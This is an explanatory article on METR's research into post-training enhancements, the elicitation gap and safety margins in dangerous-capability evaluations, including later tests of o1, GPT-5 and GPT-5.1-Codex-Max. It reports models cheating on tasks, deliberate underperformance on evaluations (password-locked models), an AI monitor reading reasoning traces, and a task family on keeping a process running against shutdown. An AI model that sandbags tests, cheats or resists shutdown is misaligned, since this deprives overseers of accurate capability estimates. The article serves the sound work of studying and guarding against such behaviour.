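# METR's research on post-training enhancements and the capability elicitation gap

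## Why a capability test needs a safety margin

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies advanced AI models, especially what they can do on a computer with little or no human help. It started as the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a research group in Berkeley, California, and became independent in December 2023. Donations pay for most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

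In March 2024 METR released a package of draft materials for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting on its own. The package's overview, *Resources*, lists a suite of tasks, guidelines for getting the best performance out of a model, an example evaluation protocol, and an experiment on how much performance rises after a model's initial training. The package rests on the observation that a score records what a model did under one set of conditions. The same model may do much more with further training, clearer instructions or better software. A company that judges a model safe on the score alone could therefore be wrong within months, even if no one has built a new model.

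One task from the experiment by METR (2024) shows where the extra ability can come from. The model has to build a small web service from a written specification, using Flask, a Python toolkit for web programs. A base model, which has had only its initial training on text, has learned to continue text, so it may respond to a specification by writing more specification. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples or human ratings until it follows instructions. Even then the model only produces text. To build anything it needs a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands, shows it the results and prompts it for the next step. With a scaffold it can write the Flask program, start it, read the error message and correct the code. The model and scaffold together are called an agent, which can be improved further in many ways, such as rewording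 the prompt, adding a tool for editing files, or having the model propose eight actions at every step and picking the best.

All of these are post-training enhancements, which are improvements made after the initial training. Elicitation means using them to get a model to show its full ability on a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance that evaluators measured and what the same model could reach with further elicitation. For example, if the scaffold accidentally cuts off the end of the Flask specification, the agent will fail, and evaluators will not learn whether the model can write a web service.

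The idea has spread well beyond METR. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that omits elicitation details as a claim only about the testing setup. It overstates METR's findings, though, in crediting METR with showing that elicitation matters much more than the choice of model version. In METR's experiment, OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, while METR's own work on the agent produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant.

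### How much enhancements can add

Three months before METR's release, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) surveyed the enhancements then in use and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

The enhancements were hard to compare because a ten-point gain on a mathematics benchmark is not the same improvement as a ten-point gain on a general knowledge test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p without an enhancement and p* with it. They estimated C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of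 5 means that the enhancement raised the benchmark score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of initial training) | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tune a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | Over 20 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
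| Prompting | Have the model reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that tries actions, reflects on its failures and searches among alternatives | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A second model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
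| Data | Fine-tune on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science benchmarks; over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

The estimate for step-by-step reasoning shows how the method works and how uncertain its numbers are. Google trained its PaLM models on the same amount of text in several sizes, so their training compute rises in proportion to their size. On school arithmetic problems, step-by-step prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters would have. The estimated gain is therefore equivalent to about 9 times more training compute (540 divided by 62). But Google had trained the largest model too little for its size, which made it a weak comparison, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models and other datasets.

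They ran no experiments and took their figures from papers by the inventors of each technique, who have good reason to pick benchmarks on which it does well. A high ratio can also mean that extra training helps little on a certain kind of task, rather than that the enhancement helps a lot. For agents, the ratio is often meaningless. A language model without a scaffold cannot start a web server however long it was trained, so there is nothing to compare the agent with.

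Even so, most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, some exceeded 20, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The low cost matters as much for safety as the gain, because far more people can afford to improve somebody else's model than to train their own. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, which few organisations can afford. They concluded that evaluators should treat a measured capability as a lower bound, and that developers could add a safety buffer, so that protective measures start below the capability level they consider dangerous. Anthropic had already adopted such a buffer.

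In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On three science and mathematics benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much from this training as they would have from ten times more initial training. An evaluator who set a safety margin in early 2024 would have had to allow for that gain without knowing it was coming.

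A week before METR published its experiment, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to forecast such gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, as part of risk assessment work at the organisation SaferAI. They wanted to know how fast a published or stolen model would improve as people found new ways to enhance it. They lowered existing estimates to suit a hypothetical average task, guessed how much the techniques within each type of enhancement overlap, and combined the five types at a discount. They counted the largest gain in full, raised the next largest to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.36, and so on, then multiplied the results. Two types with gains of 100 and 10 would yield about 400 together, where simple multiplication gives 1,000.

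Their trend line showed a compute-equivalent gain of about tenfold a year. The power of 0.6 was a guess, though, and other values that Lifland and colleagues found defensible produced gains of between fourfold and fortyfold a year. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and they came to doubt compute-equivalent gain itself because it can be infinite on a task where larger models do worse. They proposed experiments that keep the base model fixed, add enhancements in different combinations, and measure performance directly. METR kept the base model fixed when it compared versions of GPT-4.

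### What the margin has to cover

METR gave three reasons for measuring what a model could be made to do, as well as what it does as delivered. First, someone could get hold of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and fine-tune them for a harmful purpose. That person could be a thief, an employee, or anyone if the developer publishes the weights. Second, even if the weights are secure, a popular product has many users who will try all sorts of prompts and tools, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting might achieve. Third, a developer that wants a low score could tune its model to fail the test tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. That is harder to do when evaluators actively try to improve the model's performance.

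Elicitation during the test solves only part of the problem, because it cannot account for improvements that nobody has made yet. The safety margin, an allowance added to the measured capability, is meant to cover those. METR expected them to come from the developer, which may keep improving its own model before the next round of evaluation, and from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they have stolen the weights. If the developer alone controls the model, the margin only has to last until the next test. Nobody can retest a stolen model and take it back, so in that case the margin has to hold for as long as people keep finding better techniques.

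A capability test needs a safety margin even after thorough elicitation. METR thought that if a developer's team spends a month on a model and cannot get much more out of it, this is moderately good evidence that others would need a large effort to do so. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and progress in the field may later make improvements easy that are laborious now.

Davidson and colleagues suggested that a developer could also use a smaller buffer if it monitored how customers use the model and blocked risky enhancements as they appeared. This is plausible as long as the model runs on the developer's own machines and customers only send it requests. It doesn't help once someone else has the weights, which is the case that worried METR most.

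### From a score to a precaution

In METR's example protocol, evaluators run the agent on a set of tasks and combine its success rates into a single number. They then add a safety margin by adjusting that number for what could happen after the test, such as further elicitation or a larger training run. They compare the adjusted number with a threshold, and the result determines which precautions the developer has to take before it proceeds.

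The action might be releasing the model, using it inside the company, training a bigger version, or just storing the weights on a server from which someone could steal them. Each action requires a different adjustment. A developer that plans to publish the weights must allow for any fine-tuning that others might do, while one that plans to scale up must consider whether it could safely hold the larger model's weights.

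The threshold depends on how likely an agent with a given score is to cause a catastrophe, and on how much risk is acceptable. METR gave the example of keeping the risk below 1% over a company's lifetime, but noted that most industries tolerate far less.

A wide margin can force a developer to pay for safeguards against a danger that does not exist. To address this, METR proposed setting the first thresholds very cautiously and, when a model crosses one, often pausing to build better tests before spending heavily on protection. Because a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants, METR also called for independent experts to examine them.

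### The horizon score

Evaluators need a scale to express a safety margin. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person, with tasks at each level taking about four times as long as those at the level below. The right-hand column gives the success rates in the first of METR's made-up example profiles.

| Level | Human time | Example of a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
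| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick research question | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 0.94 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Repair a fault on a Linux server | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Build a phishing site with a plausible address, login page and email | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine learning paper | 0.1 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0 |
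| 6 | 64–256 hours | Find a weakness in a network, write a worm and build a botnet | 0 |

Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the seven averages to get L. The horizon score, in hours, is then

H = 4^L / 60.

The reason for the formula is easiest to see with an agent that completes every task up to some level and none above it. An agent that is perfect on levels 0, 1 and 2 and fails everything else has L = 3, and 4³ is 64 minutes, roughly the point where level 2 ends and level 3 begins. For less tidy agents, failures on short tasks cancel out against successes on long ones. In the example profile

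L = 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 3.34,

so H = 4^3.34 / 60, or about 1.7 hours. (The "time horizon" that METR has published for new models since 2025 is a different calculation.)

Every level carries the same weight, so METR can add tasks to a level without shifting the scores of all models, as would happen with a plain percentage of tasks solved. METR acknowledged that the score has weaknesses. Human working time is an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model, or how dangerous the ability to do it is. The two highest levels contained only one or two tasks. An agent with patchy results on easy tasks and some success on month-long ones can still get a respectable score, which METR advised evaluators to regard as misleading. No one had tested whether the score rises smoothly with more compute or more elicitation, which would be useful to know before using it to project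 a model's future ability.

In this example, a company must take extra precautions once an agent's score, adjusted with a safety margin, reaches 4 hours. The threshold and margins are illustrative, and METR recommended none of them. The agent in the table scores 1.7 hours before any margin is added. A margin of 0.5 levels raises L to 3.84 and doubles the score to about 3.4 hours, which is still below the threshold. A margin of 0.7 levels raises L to 4.04 and the score to about 4.5 hours, which is above it. A difference of 0.2 levels in the margin therefore changes whether the company must take precautions. The agent would gain the same 0.2 levels if its success rate on day-long tasks rose from 10% to 30% and nothing else changed.

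Evaluators had little evidence for choosing between two such margins. METR's experiment measured gains in percentage points on a separate collection of tasks, and those points can't be converted directly into levels. METR suggested that similar experiments could establish how the horizon score grows with elicitation effort. It gave no general formula for the margin and no overall mapping from scores to precautions, because it had none it felt able to defend.

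If evaluators follow the protocol and measure a horizon score below 1 hour, METR thought it unlikely that any of the actions in question, including training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would carry a substantial (more than 0.1%) risk of catastrophe. METR called this bound very conservative. It applies to the measured score, so evaluators do not add a margin before making the comparison. An agent that completes every task of up to an hour but fails all longer ones scores 1.07 hours, which is already above the bound, as is the score of the agent in the table. METR's reassurance therefore doesn't cover either agent, though this doesn't mean they are dangerous.

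Above 1 hour, the evaluators have to use their own judgement. Under METR's guidelines, they should state in their report that they believe any margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, others would later test that judgement by having a second team try to improve the model's performance and by comparing the projected capabilities with what agents turn out to do.

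## What METR measured on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

METR presented its experiment, *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, as research that could help determine how large the safety margin should be. METR wanted to know how much OpenAI's post-training had improved GPT-4 as an agent, and how much further an outside team could improve it by working on the agent itself.

### The agents

METR built four scaffolds that roughly follow its own progress over the previous year. The simplest, "basic", gives the model a short prompt that explains its situation and how to write an action. The model replies in plain text, and the scaffold extracts the action and runs it. The only tools are Python and the Bash command line. The "chat" scaffold uses OpenAI's chat format and function calling, which lets a model request a tool in a fixed structure. "All tools" adds tools for structured reasoning, editing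 files, browsing the web and viewing images, as well as revised prompts and a more robust program.

The most elaborate scaffold is "all tools" plus a reward model. At every step the agent generates eight possible actions, the reward model rates them, and the agent carries out the one with the highest rating. To make the reward model, METR took a copy of the model that generates the actions and fine-tuned it on 8,947 human ratings of actions. METR's own work therefore included some fine-tuning and extra computation as well as better software, but METR did not change the OpenAI model that proposed the actions.

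METR used three versions of GPT-4: the base model, the original March 2023 release, and the June 2023 update. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company had fine-tuned the June version to recognise when it needed to call a function and to write the call correctly. METR also used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older, weaker model.

METR left out GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced in November 2023 as the next generation of GPT-4. METR thought that GPT-4 Turbo probably had a different base model, so if it had scored higher, METR could not have told whether the improvement came from post-training or from the initial training.

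To measure OpenAI's contribution, METR first kept the basic scaffold and moved from the base model to the March version and then the June version. It then measured its own contribution by running the June version with the other three scaffolds. The base model needed a demonstration in its prompt of an agent at work, which it could imitate. METR did not run the base model with the more elaborate scaffolds, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit of OpenAI's post-training a better scaffold could have replaced.

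For comparison, METR also ran two open-source agents: the August 2023 release of AutoGPT, and an agent built with the software toolkit LangChain that used ReAct, a method where the model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR had to add its own code to handle long outputs and commands that hang, because the LangChain agent performed very poorly without it. METR had hoped for stronger agents to compare against, but some published methods, such as Reflexion, let an agent submit several answers and get feedback on each, while METR's tasks allow only one submission.

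### The tasks

METR described its 195 tasks, which fall into 12 families, as a "grab bag". It wrote some and took others from public benchmarks, choosing tasks that were easy to run and that it guessed current agents would sometimes solve and sometimes fail.

| Family | Tasks | Weight | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 50 | 20% | Answer difficult science questions, with web access |
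| GAIA | 49 | 20% | Answer questions that take several steps of research |
| Fermi estimates | 38 | 15% | Make rough numerical estimates without the internet |
| Black-box optimisation | 14 | 6% | Find the input that gets the highest value from an unknown function |
| Advent of Code | 9 | 11% | Solve programming puzzles from December 2023 |
| SadServers | 17 | 7% | Repair a fault on a server |
| Web server | 6 | 7% | Build a small Flask service from a specification |
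| Avoiding shutdown | 4 | 5% | Keep a process running while another program tries to stop it |
| Game cloning | 3 | 4% | Work out how a web-based game behaves and reproduce it |
| Voice cloning | 2 | 2% | Create a recording in a particular person's voice |
| Hack The Box | 2 | 2% | Solve very easy hacking challenges |
| Machine learning | 1 | 1% | Fine-tune an image classifier on photographs of food |

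METR classed the first four families as question answering and reasoning, and they carry about 61% of the weight. They would have carried 77% if every task had counted equally. METR tripled the weight of families with fewer than ten tasks by running each of their tasks three times, but acknowledged that question answering still counted for too much.

These questions do require an agent to act. In one sample question from *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023), the assistant has to look up on a US government website how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne. People answered 92% of the benchmark's questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. METR used a selection of questions from the easier two of the three difficulty levels.

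METR removed any task it had used while developing or training its agents. Otherwise its scaffolds might have scored well because METR had adapted them to those tasks, and the gain would not have carried over to new ones.

METR gave each agent a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Long attempts used up the budget quickly because METR counted the full prompt again at every step. The agent with the reward model used about twice as many tokens per step because both models had to read everything. Success rates had still levelled off by the time the agents reached the limit, so more tokens would probably not have helped these particular agents much.

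### The results

| What changed | Success rate before | Success rate after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, with the basic scaffold | 5±2% | 30±6% | 26 percentage points |
| METR's work on the agent, with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 | 30±6% | 38±6% | 8 percentage points, not statistically significant |

METR reported a gain of 26 percentage points, although the rounded success rates in the first row differ by 25. METR compared this with the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent, which was about as large. Calculating a compute-equivalent gain would have required knowing GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

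OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams and the post-trained model 74.0%, so the base model's 5% score on METR's tasks does not mean that it knew very little. The exam prompts contained worked examples and the model only had to pick a letter, whereas on METR's tasks it had to choose an action, read the result and continue until the job was done. Together, the results suggest that OpenAI's post-training mostly made existing knowledge usable in an agent, as one would expect if a base model has a large elicitation gap. However, they come from different tests, and OpenAI warned that free-response questions were hard to compare because its method favoured a model that follows instructions.

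Evaluators should therefore test a model only after it has been fine-tuned to act as an agent. METR's elicitation guidelines call for at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal.

Both open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. METR took this as a sign that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. The 8-point gain was measured from a basic agent that already worked fairly well, so a team that started with AutoGPT and ended with METR's best agent would have recorded a larger gain from the same model. Later comparisons have produced equally uneven results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds, while *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found small, mixed changes on one of its three benchmarks.

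### How certain the smaller gain is

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, which METR calculated by bootstrapping. It drew many random samples of tasks from the set, with repeats allowed, and calculated the success rate on each one. The spread of these rates shows how much an agent's score depends on which tasks METR happened to include.

These intervals describe each agent separately, and METR gave none for the difference between two agents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate one when the scores are independent, which is to square the two uncertainties, add them and take the square root. For METR's work on the agent this gives

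√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5,

so the gain is 8±8.5 points, which could be anything from a very slight loss to an improvement of about 16 points. For OpenAI's post-training the same formula gives √(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.3, and a gain of between 20 and 32 points.

The smaller gain is not statistically significant because its interval includes zero. The best estimate is still 8 points, and the data fit a gain of 16 points about as well as they fit no gain. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a statistical guide for biologists, that a significance test assumes there is no effect and measures how surprising the data would then be. Unsurprising data therefore can't prove that there is no effect. Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible have to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and then show that their interval excludes it. METR set no such limit, and its data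 do not rule out a gain of 10 points, which an evaluator might consider enough to change a safety decision.

An experiment of this size would often miss a real improvement. Miller gives an example in which two models each answer 198 questions once. Under his assumptions, the true difference has to be about 13 points for the comparison to detect it 80% of the time. By the same calculation, the comparison would detect a true difference of 8 points only about 40% of the time. METR also ran most of its tasks once. In Miller's example, having the models answer every question ten times would lower the detectable difference from 13 points to 7.5.

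The simple formula may also overstate the uncertainty, because METR gave both agents the same tasks. A hard task is likely to be hard for both, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the luck in choosing tasks. METR did not report the correlation between the two agents' results, but if it were 0.5, the gain would be 8±6 points, which would be statistically significant.

Tasks within a family resemble each other, so an agent that can repair one server can probably repair several. METR resampled individual tasks as if they were unrelated, which tends to make the intervals too narrow. When Miller allowed for related questions in three real benchmarks, the uncertainty grew by a factor of 1.1 to 3. METR's later paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), resampled whole families as well as tasks and attempts.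 If the true uncertainty in the 2024 experiment were three times what the simple formula gives, the gain from OpenAI's post-training would still be clear, at 26±19 points, but the gain from METR's work on the agent would be 8±25 points, too uncertain to show whether that work helped.

### Why both gains could be too high or too low

Besides the statistical uncertainty, the comparison has a bias that a larger sample of the same tasks would not correct. METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model and thought better results were likely possible. A better prompt would raise the starting score of 5% and shrink the 26-point gain, though METR pointed out that writing that prompt would itself be elicitation. The first gain is best read as the difference between a lightly prompted base model and a professionally fine-tuned one.

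METR's choice of tasks probably exaggerated both gains. For some families, it first tried a few tasks with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if the agent succeeded at least once. To see how selection can exaggerate a gain, consider a collection of 100 tasks, of which every agent solves 30 and none solves another 40. If a better scaffold helps an agent solve 15 more of the remaining 30, its score rises by 15 points on the whole collection but by 50 points on a test of only those 30. METR's selection was much less extreme than this, but it favoured tasks on which agents of about GPT-4's ability would differ.

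METR had less access to GPT-4 than OpenAI or a thief with the weights would have, and a safety margin has to cover both. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, which supported training only on examples of good output and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. In November 2023, OpenAI reported that getting meaningful improvements from fine-tuning took more work with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. That could mean that GPT-4 had less left to gain, or that the available method suited it poorly. METR's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

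METR also left obvious techniques untried, such as fine-tuning the action-proposing model on human demonstrations. The 8-point gain came from one team's somewhat idiosyncratic choices, so it doesn't set an upper limit on what agent design could add to GPT-4.

METR's choice of tasks may understate how much the models could still improve. OpenAI has commercial reasons to make its models good at coding and answering questions, but much less reason to train them in the skills that worry evaluators, such as acquiring resources without permission. METR thought that easy gains might remain in those skills. This is plausible, but METR had no measurement to support it because it did not design the 195 tasks to test for dangerous capabilities.

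The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is also biased, because METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then largely transferred them to the older model. The GPT-3.5 Turbo agents might have done better with equal attention, which would have made the gain from moving to GPT-4 look smaller. In that case, the gain from OpenAI's post-training would have been larger than the gain from moving to GPT-4.

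### From percentage points to a margin

In its evaluation protocol, METR cites the experiment as a source of rough estimates of the elicitation gap. But METR did not sort the 195 tasks into the seven levels of the horizon score, so an evaluator can't tell how much an 8-point gain would change that score.

The implied increase in the horizon score varies widely with the assumptions. If the success rate rose by 8 points at all seven levels, L would rise by 0.56 and the horizon score would more than double. But the tasks were moderately easy, so the gain might apply to only two levels, in which case L would rise by 0.16 and the score by about 25%. A gain of 16 points at every level, using the upper end of the interval, would multiply the score by almost five.

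The evaluator also has to know which improvements the measured score already includes. A score from a finished model, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, includes the benefit of OpenAI's post-training up to that point, so adding another 26 points for it would count the same work twice. An evaluator testing a base model or an early version still in development would need to add a much larger allowance than for a finished model. The 8-point gain is more relevant to a finished model, but it reflects what METR achieved with limited access and the methods of early 2024.

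METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make an agent dramatically more capable once a developer has competently fine-tuned the model for the role. The data are consistent with that if "dramatically" means about as much as the 26-point gain, but they don't support allowing only a small margin for further gains. METR considered the results good enough only for "very approximate" estimates of performance after more elicitation, and expected that others could do significantly better, especially with access to the weights.

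## How evaluators look for hidden ability, and what later tests found

A safety margin can be smaller if evaluators have already brought out most of a model's ability. METR's March 2024 package included guidelines for bringing out that ability, in which evaluators improve the agent on a development set of tasks and then score it on a separate test set. Nobody can try every improvement, so METR proposed reading the remaining failures and judging which ones someone could easily fix.

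### Sorting the failures

Evaluators begin with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold they have. The scaffold should at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and manage tasks whose history is too long for the model to read at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluators should use the best-performing one. They then run the agent on the development set and sort its failures.

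| Kind of failure | Examples from METR | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix every one | Fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
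| Tradeoff | The agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that works across tasks, or decide to patch such failures wherever they occur | Leave it as a failure, or patch it if that was the decision |

The evaluators repeat this until they have fixed all the spurious failures and worked on every other major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they may stop after working on the five most important.

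Suppose an agent fails the Flask task on the test set. It wrote the whole program but submitted it without ever running it, with nine tenths of its token budget unused, and the service crashes at the first request. METR's guidelines class this as a spurious failure because an attentive person with no programming knowledge could spot it, and a simple reminder would prevent it on almost any task. The evaluators change the scaffold to show how many tokens are left and to remind the agent to check its answer, then run the task again.

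This time the agent tests every function so thoroughly that it runs out of tokens before finishing the service. Telling it to check less would help here but might bring back careless mistakes elsewhere. If the evaluators decided during development to patch such failures, they do so and run the agent again. Now the agent finishes, but it has misunderstood how the service should handle two simultaneous requests. The evaluators had already tried and failed to improve this kind of reasoning on the development set, so they record a real failure.

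METR's guidelines would have allowed the evaluators to count the first attempt as a success, even though the agent still could not do the task. Such decisions can change a score substantially. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 20 runs, fails 6 for spurious reasons and fails 6 for real ones has a success rate of 40% if the evaluators correct nothing and 70% if they count every spurious failure as a success. A METR researcher later estimated that a small amount of work could fix only about half of the problems METR had classed as spurious in earlier models. Counting half of the spurious failures as successes would give a rate of 55%.

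The opposite mistake is to treat an easily fixed failure as a real limit on the model's ability, which makes the score too low. A developer that hopes to avoid expensive precautions has a motive to make this mistake.

### Warning signs and the signed report

METR suggested that a third party read the transcripts and check the reason given for each failure. Excluding or rerunning tasks because of spurious failures should never lower the total score, and METR would treat a significant drop as evidence of gaming. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have fitted the agent too closely to the development tasks.

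Success rates should fall from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. Frequent failure on easy tasks may indicate poor elicitation, and occasional success on very hard ones may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass. Evaluators should also investigate when scores on repeated attempts at one task vary widely, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, because the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing.

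Scores can also be too high because the model has memorised a solution or a bug has let a wrong answer pass. METR set stricter conditions for correcting these errors, since a developer could lower its model's score by declaring inconvenient successes invalid. To show memorisation, evaluators need specific evidence, such as long passages copied from a known solution, rather than just an unusually good result.

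Evaluators can test the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which a developer has trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should recover the full score without the password. METR recommended this test but did not require it.

Finally, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write a report explaining what went wrong. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They do not have to rule out that another team would find a way after trying a hundred ideas.

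When METR published the guidelines, it had not completed an evaluation by this method or tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The method depends heavily on whether evaluators can tell from reading a failure how hard it would be to fix, and METR had only its own experience to judge this by.

METR has kept the core of the approach. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. They also check whether the agent had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

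### The o1 models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and a smaller version called o1-mini in September 2024. METR found that neither did better than the best public model it had tested. But it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities, because small changes to the scaffold had improved performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

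METR reported in January 2025 that a pre-release version of o1 at first performed slightly below the level people reached in one hour on a set of 77 tasks. After METR tailored the scaffold to the model, o1 performed at about the level people reached in two hours.

This effect was larger than METR's experiment with GPT-4 would suggest. In that experiment, work on the agent produced a gain too small to be statistically significant, although the two results use different scales. One likely reason for the difference is that METR had developed its scaffolds on older models, which did not reason at length before acting. If so, a margin based on one generation of models may be too small for the next, particularly when developers change their training methods.

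### Checking GPT-5 for underestimation

A model might also score badly because it is deliberately underperforming, or because its developer knows a technique that the evaluators don't. METR looked into both possibilities when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how the organization used an AI monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning traces, the text the model produces while working through a problem. The traces helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and they also revealed many cases of cheating.

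OpenAI also answered a checklist of assurances, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR cut the checklist's specific wording from its public report, though METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the cuts affected the report's conclusions.

METR published a summary of such assurances in November 2025, when it evaluated a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The assurance about sharing techniques addresses a weakness of the 2024 experiment, in which METR could not know how well OpenAI could make GPT-4 perform. But METR did not verify the statements, and they would not cover a technique that improves performance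 only moderately.

By then METR was reporting its results as a time horizon, the task length at which an agent's predicted success rate is 50%. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from that length. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then tested how much its own choices had affected the estimate.

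| Version of the analysis | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out 7 faulty or ambiguous tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Count cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Make both changes | About 5 h 15 min |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a somewhat different set of tasks | Under 1 h |

The first correction is one-sided, because METR looked for faulty tasks only among the failures. The correction raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same 28%, so it barely changed the comparison between the two models. METR also allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, though it described this evidence as weak.

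METR's allowance for future progress was much larger than any of these corrections. METR projected the past growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models six months ahead, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. The pessimistic end of this projection was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR set an upper bound of 20 hours to cover other reasonable ways to calculate it. Unlike the margin in the 2024 protocol, this allowance is based on the trend across successive models, so it includes the effects of new training as well as better elicitation.

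### The dispute over specialised agents

METR runs most of its tests with two general-purpose scaffolds, the simple ReAct loop and the more elaborate Triframe. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies compare the proposals. Critics object that AI companies have put far more work into their own coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. If those agents are better, METR's time horizons are too low.

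In February 2026, a METR researcher tested this with two models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ran with ReAct and with Claude Code, on a budget of 8 million tokens per task. GPT-5 ran with Triframe and with Codex, on a budget of 16 million. Preliminary results suggested that each model was paired with the better of METR's two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. The researcher adjusted the commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, to show how many tokens were left and to retry requests that timed out. The researcher also looked for technical faults in tasks where these agents did much worse, and restored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected over extra spaces or line breaks.

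METR compared the scaffolds by repeatedly resampling its results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, so the evidence leaned towards Triframe. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, so a shortage of tokens probably does not explain the result.

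The comparison is also limited because it used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may be much better suited to the Codex scaffold. The researcher doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would matter for a safety margin, though, since the best models take between four and seven months to double their time horizon, according to METR's trend lines.

The commercial agents also made mistakes that look fixable. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code sometimes used up its limited queries by running a script that did not print the answers. METR's 2024 guidelines classify the mistaken belief that a human is sharing the work as a spurious failure. The researcher thought better prompts could improve both agents moderately. The experiment therefore compared METR's scaffolds with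 the products roughly as companies ship them, and versions of Codex or Claude Code adapted to work alone might do better.

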